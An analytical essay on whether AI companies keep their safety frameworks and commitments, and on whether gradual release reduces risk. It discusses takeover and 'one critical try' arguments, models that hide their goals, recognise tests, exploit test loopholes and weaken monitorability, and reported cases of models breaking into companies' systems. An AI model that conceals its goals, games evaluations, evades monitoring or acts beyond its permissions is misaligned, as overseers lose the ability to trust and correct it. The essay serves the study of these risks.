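The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and much more than their frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the six areas for an overall score, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

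Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) scored below 1. The companies did worst on "existential safety", meaning plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. No company got higher than a D+ in that area.

These grades depend heavily on the experts' judgement. The institute set no fixed weights within an area, and it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. One of the seven experts founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. A company can also lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about policy, because one indicator records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence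 until scientists agree that it is safe.

The index also combines all three questions. Its indicators include the contents of frameworks, adherence to the Seoul commitments, and harms such as deaths that families have blamed on chatbots. This makes sense for an overall judgement, but a company graded C could have kept weak promises or broken strong ones.

The two studies are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators to assess frameworks. They still give very different impressions of Anthropic. The experts gave its framework a B−, while Stelling and colleagues gave an earlier version 34%. Both studies rank the top companies similarly, so the ranking is probably more informative than the grades.

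### The White House commitments

The most systematic evidence on whether companies keep their promises concerns an older set, the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its model for dangers. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

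The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them, with an average score of 92%. That average is somewhat inflated, because only eight of the 16 companies made models that generate sound or images, and most of the others got full marks by default. The eight that made such models still averaged 84%.

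The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of them scored zero, and none got full marks. The companies also did poorly, at 34%, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

A zero here means that the company published no adequate evidence of keeping the promise, though it may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly on their models. A company that did everything it promised but published evidence for only half of it would score 50%. The distinction matters most for the security of model weights, because companies have good reason not to reveal their protections to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, so companies can disclose some information safely. Some of the companies with zeros also developed few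 models of their own and had little to protect.

Scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

Two researchers independently scored every item and initially disagreed on about a quarter, largely because the commitments were vague. If two people who have studied a promise closely cannot agree on whether a company kept it, the company can probably defend almost any behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest stating in advance what evidence would show that a company had kept a promise, and having companies report on their progress after six months.

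### Microsoft's test in India

One of the earliest disputes concerned a private agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021, to review powerful models before their first release. It said they had used this process for GPT-4.

But Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022, through its Bing search engine and without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the users did not know they were trying a new model.

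Microsoft's account changed. When asked about the Indian tests in 2023, it said that the chat feature there used "earlier models", according to Semafor. It later denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. Its 2023 statement about the board may have been true, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before the wider launch, but Microsoft didn't mention in it that it had skipped the review once.

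OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also failed to tell the company's board of directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Altman had told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

A test in one country is a reasonable first stage. This one produced useful warnings from some early testers, who reported problems with the chatbot months before Bing's threats and declarations of love made news in February 2023. But Microsoft had skipped the check required before the test, and it does not seem to have learned enough from the test to avoid trouble at the next stage.

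### Late documents from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a short version of a system card. It published one on 16 April, and outside experts complained that it said little about safety. Google had promised the White House that it would report on significant new models, and had promised in Seoul to be open about how it was managing severe risks.

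Google replied that the March version was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that it was honouring those commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

Calling the model "experimental" does not excuse the late safety report, because Google offered the model to paying subscribers immediately and to free users within days, not just to a few testers. A safety report is meant to inform people who may be affected by a model, so its deadline should depend on how many people can use the model, not on what the company calls the release. The delay itself probably did little harm, since Google may well have finished the tests in time, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

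xAI was later still. It had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025, but published only a draft, with a promise to revise it within three months. It missed that deadline too and released the final version in August.

In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its draft safety framework said that it would share evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. xAI published a card about six weeks later.

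Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the limits in xAI's draft, and that the final version no longer had those limits. xAI could argue that a draft is not a promise and is meant to be changed. But the model exceeded the limits before xAI removed them, and without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether xAI removed them because it had found a flaw in the tests or because the result was inconvenient.

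Six other companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had not published a framework at all by the time of the study. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. These are clearer breaches than most of the famous disputes, because identifying them doesn't require interpreting the wording of a commitment.

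### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced abilities and action against abusive users.

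*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's framework also called for safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived people, hid its abilities or sabotaged safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, could find no sign of these safeguards and said that OpenAI had left them out.

OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, relying on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the report it published with the model.

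Nathan Calvin of Encode did not think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group also doubted that OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored highest on tests of how long a task AI could complete by itself.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It could not show that the model had dangerous hacking skills, so it assumed the model had them. It had no definitive way to measure autonomy either, but it relied on indirect tests and concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary. Assuming that a dangerous capability is present is the right response to uncertainty at a gate, and OpenAI took that approach with Astra that August.

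Unlike the earlier disputes, this one could lead to a fine. California's SB 53, which had taken effect a month before, allows fines for large developers that break their own frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets each company choose its own plan and change it when necessary. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

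The critics have the better argument about procedure. A company that finds an ambiguity in its own rule should resolve it before the rule applies, and preferably not in its own favour. It is less clear that the decision made this release more dangerous, since OpenAI had safeguards against people misusing the model. But the disputed safeguards addressed a different risk, that a model might act against its developers' wishes. That risk was plausible, since other OpenAI models broke into real companies' systems in July.

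### Was an OpenAI model already Critical in July?

That attack led to another dispute about OpenAI's framework. In July, Fortune (2026) asked outside experts whether the company had already passed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Calvin thought it "looks awfully like" the model met the criteria, and Johnston agreed that this was the plain reading. If they were right, OpenAI needed much stronger safeguards before it could continue development.

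The definition is open to interpretation, because one way to earn a Critical rating is to succeed against *many* well-protected systems. The models had broken into five organisations, but outsiders could not tell how well protected their systems were.

The rating may have mattered less than usual here, because OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls anyway. But OpenAI chose how much to pause and for how long, and it also decided whether the rating applied, even though the rating would have burdened the company.

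### A resignation and a statement

Documents are little help in judging how seriously a company takes its rules, so testimony from employees can be valuable. By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

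Robinson's view deserves more weight than most outsiders', because the person in charge of safety reports can see how test results become public claims. But calling a culture "broken" does not identify a promise that OpenAI broke or a report that was wrong. OpenAI's reply also has some support, since the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier. Both could be right, because a company can make a good decision about one model and still have a culture that makes such decisions harder than they should be.

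Criticism of Anthropic came mainly from outside. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

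A thousand signatures show that many people share a concern, but they are not all independent evidence, since most signatories had the same public information. Some of the people involved also have other interests. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, whose index had ranked Anthropic first in July. That ranking is compatible with the concern, because the best company in a dangerous industry may still be unsafe.

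The organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. That is mainly evidence that its promises became less demanding, and does not show that it is breaking its current ones. The accusation of racing is about the company's whole strategy, so it would still apply even if Anthropic followed every word of its current policy.

### Models that companies held back

The companies have also delayed or withheld models, somewhat to their own disadvantage. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests, then released it in August. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to defenders first, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

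These decisions are good evidence that safety concerns can change what a company releases, but weaker evidence that companies keep their promises, because the written promises often did not require these decisions. With Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, the companies were more careful than their frameworks required.

Some delays originated outside the companies. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, note that OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. OpenAI deserves credit for cooperating, but the delay is weak evidence of what it would have done without the request.

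Outsiders also see a biased sample. A company that withholds a model for safety reasons has an incentive to announce it, while one that considers a delay and decides against it will usually say nothing. Counting announced delays therefore cannot show how often companies put safety ahead of a launch date when the two conflict.

### Did keeping the promises make AI safer?

Whether a promise reduced risk depends on what the company would have done without it. Every company in the White House study reported on its models' capabilities, for example, but companies advertise those anyway, so that promise probably changed very little. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies say what they did differently because of a commitment, which would be more useful than a list of everything they do.

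The most convincing example of a kept promise may be Anthropic's introduction of its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The company could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, and its policy specified what to do in that case. Preparing in advance probably made the protections better and quicker to introduce, though Anthropic might have added similar ones without a policy. Even in this case, the company relaxed part of the security standard a week before applying it.

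A company can also keep a promise with a measure that does not work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in tests by the research group FAR.AI, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. All four developers had published frameworks and could truthfully say they had safeguards.

Promises to test models have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues found that testing before release had become less reliable, partly because models had learned to exploit loopholes in the tests. A company that has evaluated every new model since promising to do so in 2023 may be getting less safety from those evaluations each year.

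## Does releasing AI gradually reduce the risk?

Gradual release probably reduces the risk of harms that appear early and that people can notice and correct. It protects much less against a rare catastrophe or a model that hides what it would do with more power. Nobody has run a controlled comparison, which would require releasing the same model both gradually and all at once, so both sides of the debate rely mainly on reasoning.

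### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI releases a series of increasingly capable models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer, an approach it calls *iterative deployment*. In its 2023 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that developers needed to learn from real use because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also argued that a gradual transition would give people time to adapt the economy and write regulations, and that frequent small steps would mean fewer situations in which developers have "one shot to get it right".

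Real use can reveal problems such as the Bing chatbot's threats and declarations of love, which embarrassed Microsoft without doing much lasting harm. But a company learns only if someone acts on the reports, and early testers had already warned Microsoft.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases its argument for gradual release on the expectation that AI will progress through a series of systems, each more useful than the last. It argues that developers can learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump, in which case developers could only practise on weaker systems by treating them as more dangerous than they seemed.

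Whether society can adapt to gradual releases depends on their pace. Small steps in quick succession give a government little more time than one large step would. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) points out that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them, such as seatbelts. But US regulators did not require seatbelts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after the first Model T. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to the public within about four months. New York's legislature passed its frontier AI law in 2025, and the law takes effect in 2027.

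OpenAI has never argued for releasing everything. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans if deployment began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious people or accelerating an unsafe race. In 2025 it added that it might limit a dangerous model to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the model developed. For instance, a company could withhold a model that finds software flaws and publish only the fixes.

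### When there is no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that developers can't rely on iteration to make very powerful AI safe. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides AI development into "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who try to change its goals, and "after", when it could succeed at both and so must never try. Developers can safely learn from mistakes only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second.

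They compare this to choosing a national dictator by first making a colleague the pretend dictator of a town, where he may behave well only because the townspeople can still throw him out. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, adds that lending a man ten dollars can't show whether he is safe with a billion.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers learn something from weaker models but argues that they will not learn enough, and he points to space probes as an example. NASA lost its $813 million Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked into the feed lines during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but it could not fully reproduce the flight in tests on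 Earth.

A mistake can also disable the means of correcting it. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive a repair. A company that plans to retrain or switch off a misbehaving model has to consider whether the misbehaviour could interfere with that plan.

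The best reply is *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) by Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI. Barak argues that AI's abilities have grown continuously and that companies give each generation somewhat more responsibility than the last. For the first serious failure to be fatal, he argues, a model would have to care about nothing except a takeover, be willing to leave the takeover to a later model, and hide all this perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He thinks people are much more likely to see a series of increasingly large failures. He concedes that they might "explain away" those failures, in which case humanity would have had many chances and missed them all.

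This reassurance depends on when models become good at hiding their goals. Suppose ten generations separate today's models from one that could take over, all ten have dangerous hidden goals, and researchers have an independent 30% chance of exposing each. They would have a 97% chance of exposing at least one. If every model after the third can hide reliably, that chance drops to 66%. One commenter on Barak's essay points out that models clumsy enough to get caught may differ in important ways from models that can hide. Methods that work on the clumsy models might therefore fail on the others.

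Another reply is to avoid the situation altogether. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that developers face a critical try once an AI could take over if it chose to, but he thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI ever can. It would be harder to keep a group of AIs from being able to take over together, because people may need some powerful AIs to guard against others. Gradual release helps prevent any single AI from gaining that power by giving defenders time to prepare. It helps less against a group, because each stage also gives AIs a larger role in the systems that would have to resist them.

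A good record so far does not settle the argument. Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, observes that people can probably fix the problems they can see, so any problem that kills everyone would most likely be one that trial and error misses. But Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that such a problem is likely. Lawfare's review of their book notes that they leave open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. They do show that good behaviour by weak models is poor evidence of safety at the one stage where a mistake would be final.

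### Each release can speed up competitors

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes OpenAI's concern about "acceleration risk", the danger that releasing GPT-4 would start a race, lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. This was one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety work before the launch. Expert forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk, as would giving the launch less publicity than GPT-3 had received.

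OpenAI launched GPT-4 without waiting the extra six months. It doubted that a quiet launch would help much when a model has striking new abilities that anyone can try. Nobody can check the forecasts, because GPT-4 launched only once and there is no other launch to compare it with.

When a company gives a model to 50 organisations and announces what it can do, competitors learn that those abilities are achievable, even if they never use the model. Limiting access in the first stage therefore exposes few people to the hazard, but the release may speed up the race between developers almost as much as a full release would.

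One argument for releasing anyway is that a company that holds back alone may fall behind, and that the public loses sight of what is coming if the company keeps developing in private. This is a reason for companies to slow down together. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 essay that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter in 2026 that about 1,337 employees had asked the United States to help them pace AI progress. If governments set the pace for everyone, a company could spend an extra month on a stage without falling a month behind its rivals.

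### Getting used to danger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, and some had warned against launching in the cold.

The sociologist Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), found no misconduct behind the decision to launch. Each time the engineers found damage, they studied it, made a repair or adjustment, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. When more damage appeared, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted, so their standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan called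 this the *normalisation of deviance*.

The engineers believed their analysis. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", Vaughan wrote, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. But the shuttle had flown only 24 times before the Challenger launch, and by the rule of three, 24 safe flights are consistent with losing about 1 in 8. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle when it was still experimental. Many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so one more anomaly did not look like a warning. Neither did the falling foam that led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

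AI companies work in similar conditions, since they find some misbehaviour in nearly every new model. They also relax their precautions after successes. For example, OpenAI gave its first Critical-rated model to selected organisations before releasing it to the public, but released the next one 11 weeks later without that stage.

Some such changes may be reasonable, since the purpose of a trial is to let people relax precautions if it goes well. But it is hard to tell justified confidence from complacency. OpenAI's 2025 essay describes the company's handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this and says that releasing GPT-2 gradually was already iterative deployment. If he is right, OpenAI has come close to treating the success of a careful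 release as evidence that the care was unnecessary.

A company can guard against this by deciding before a release what evidence would justify weaker precautions, then judging each later model against that original standard as well as against the previous model.

### Models that behave differently in tests

A gate reduces risk only to the extent that people have good evidence when they decide whether to proceed. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and monitoring is not a dependable substitute for testing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

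Supporters of iterative deployment can argue that if a model behaves well in tests only because it responds to signs of a test, such as an artificial-looking task, a small release will expose its bad behavior while few people depend on it. But a small release won't expose a model that responds to opportunity, because it offers little more opportunity than a test does. Yudkowsky's borrower, for example, would return the ten dollars whether or not he knew he was being tested.

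An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes preparing for mistakes by "putting up bumpers", like those that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would combine many ways of spotting a misaligned model, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour, studies of the model's internal workings and monitoring after release. If they found a problem, they could correct course, even after deployment. The plan is sensible if the methods are largely independent, as intended, but several of them could fail together if the model can recognise when it is being watched. Studying the model's internal workings is especially useful because it does not rely on the model behaving naturally.

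### Have the 2026 models reached the danger zone?

In the essay *Staged release*, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that staging small improvements mattered little outside a "danger zone" where even a fairly small advance could enable catastrophic misuse. He tentatively suggested that companies in that zone should first release a model without fine-tuning or powerful *scaffolding*, the software that helps a model carry out long tasks. Alternatively, they could limit fuller access to trusted users, or to a group of other users small enough for staff to monitor closely.

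For hacking, AI has very probably reached that zone. GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete an attack on a browser by itself, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released eight weeks after Sol's general release, could. This also complicates OpenAI's argument from continuous progress, because a steadily improving model can still go quite suddenly from almost succeeding at an attack to succeeding.

The evidence on biological weapons is less clear, since companies' tests have neither established the danger nor ruled it out. There is no public evidence that any current model could take over from humans, and METR judged the catastrophic risk from automated research at Anthropic to be low.

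Stein-Perlman was writing about misuse by people outside the company, which a staged release can limit. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, so no plan for releasing them to customers could have prevented the attack. The stages have to begin well before release to address that kind of danger.

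### Five kinds of harm

How well staging reduces risk depends on the kind of harm. The judgements below come from reasoning about typical cases, and exceptions are easy to imagine.

| Harm | Would it appear early? | Would anyone notice? | Could people reverse it? | Value of gradual release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misuse, such as scams | Yes | Often, but not who used AI | Partly | High |
| Cyberattack | Usually, in smaller attacks | Sometimes, and often late | Developers can repair flaws but not retrieve stolen data | High if defenders use the time |
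| Biological misuse | Probably not | Perhaps only when people fall ill | No, if a disease spreads | Low as a test, higher as a limit on access |
| Misaligned action | Careless mistakes would, concealed plans might not | Only with good monitoring | Usually, while the model is weak | High for mistakes, low for concealed plans |
| Misuse of open weights | Often, but outside the developer's view | Less often than with a hosted model | No | High before the weights are public, low afterwards |

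Iterative deployment is best suited to reducing misuse such as scams, because they happen often and a company can block a method once it knows about it. Even for this kind of misuse, Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe the harms are, although they found many documented cases of people using AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images.

A limited first stage gives defenders a head start against cyberattacks, as in Project Glasswing. The developer may also see early signs of misuse, as several companies have when criminals and state-linked groups used their models.

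By contrast, biological misuse may be too rare to show up in a small first release. Suppose 1 user in 10 million would try to make a biological weapon. A first stage with 1,000 users would almost certainly include none of them, while a release to 700 million people would include about 70. A first stage without any attempts would therefore reveal almost nothing about the danger of the second. The company has to rely on its tests and safeguards, and on keeping the most dangerous abilities away from the public.

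The evidence on misaligned action supports both Barak and his critics. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were visible, fell far short of catastrophe and led to improvements, much as he predicted. But Anthropic took about seven months to find one of them, and a model that deliberately hid its actions would be even harder to catch.

For open-weight models, gradual release is useful mainly for deciding whether to publish the weights at all. Keeping a model closed at first also protects people only until other companies release open models with similar abilities. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. At the newer rate, if a closed model released in April had a dangerous new hacking skill, anyone might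 be able to download a model with the same skill between August and November.
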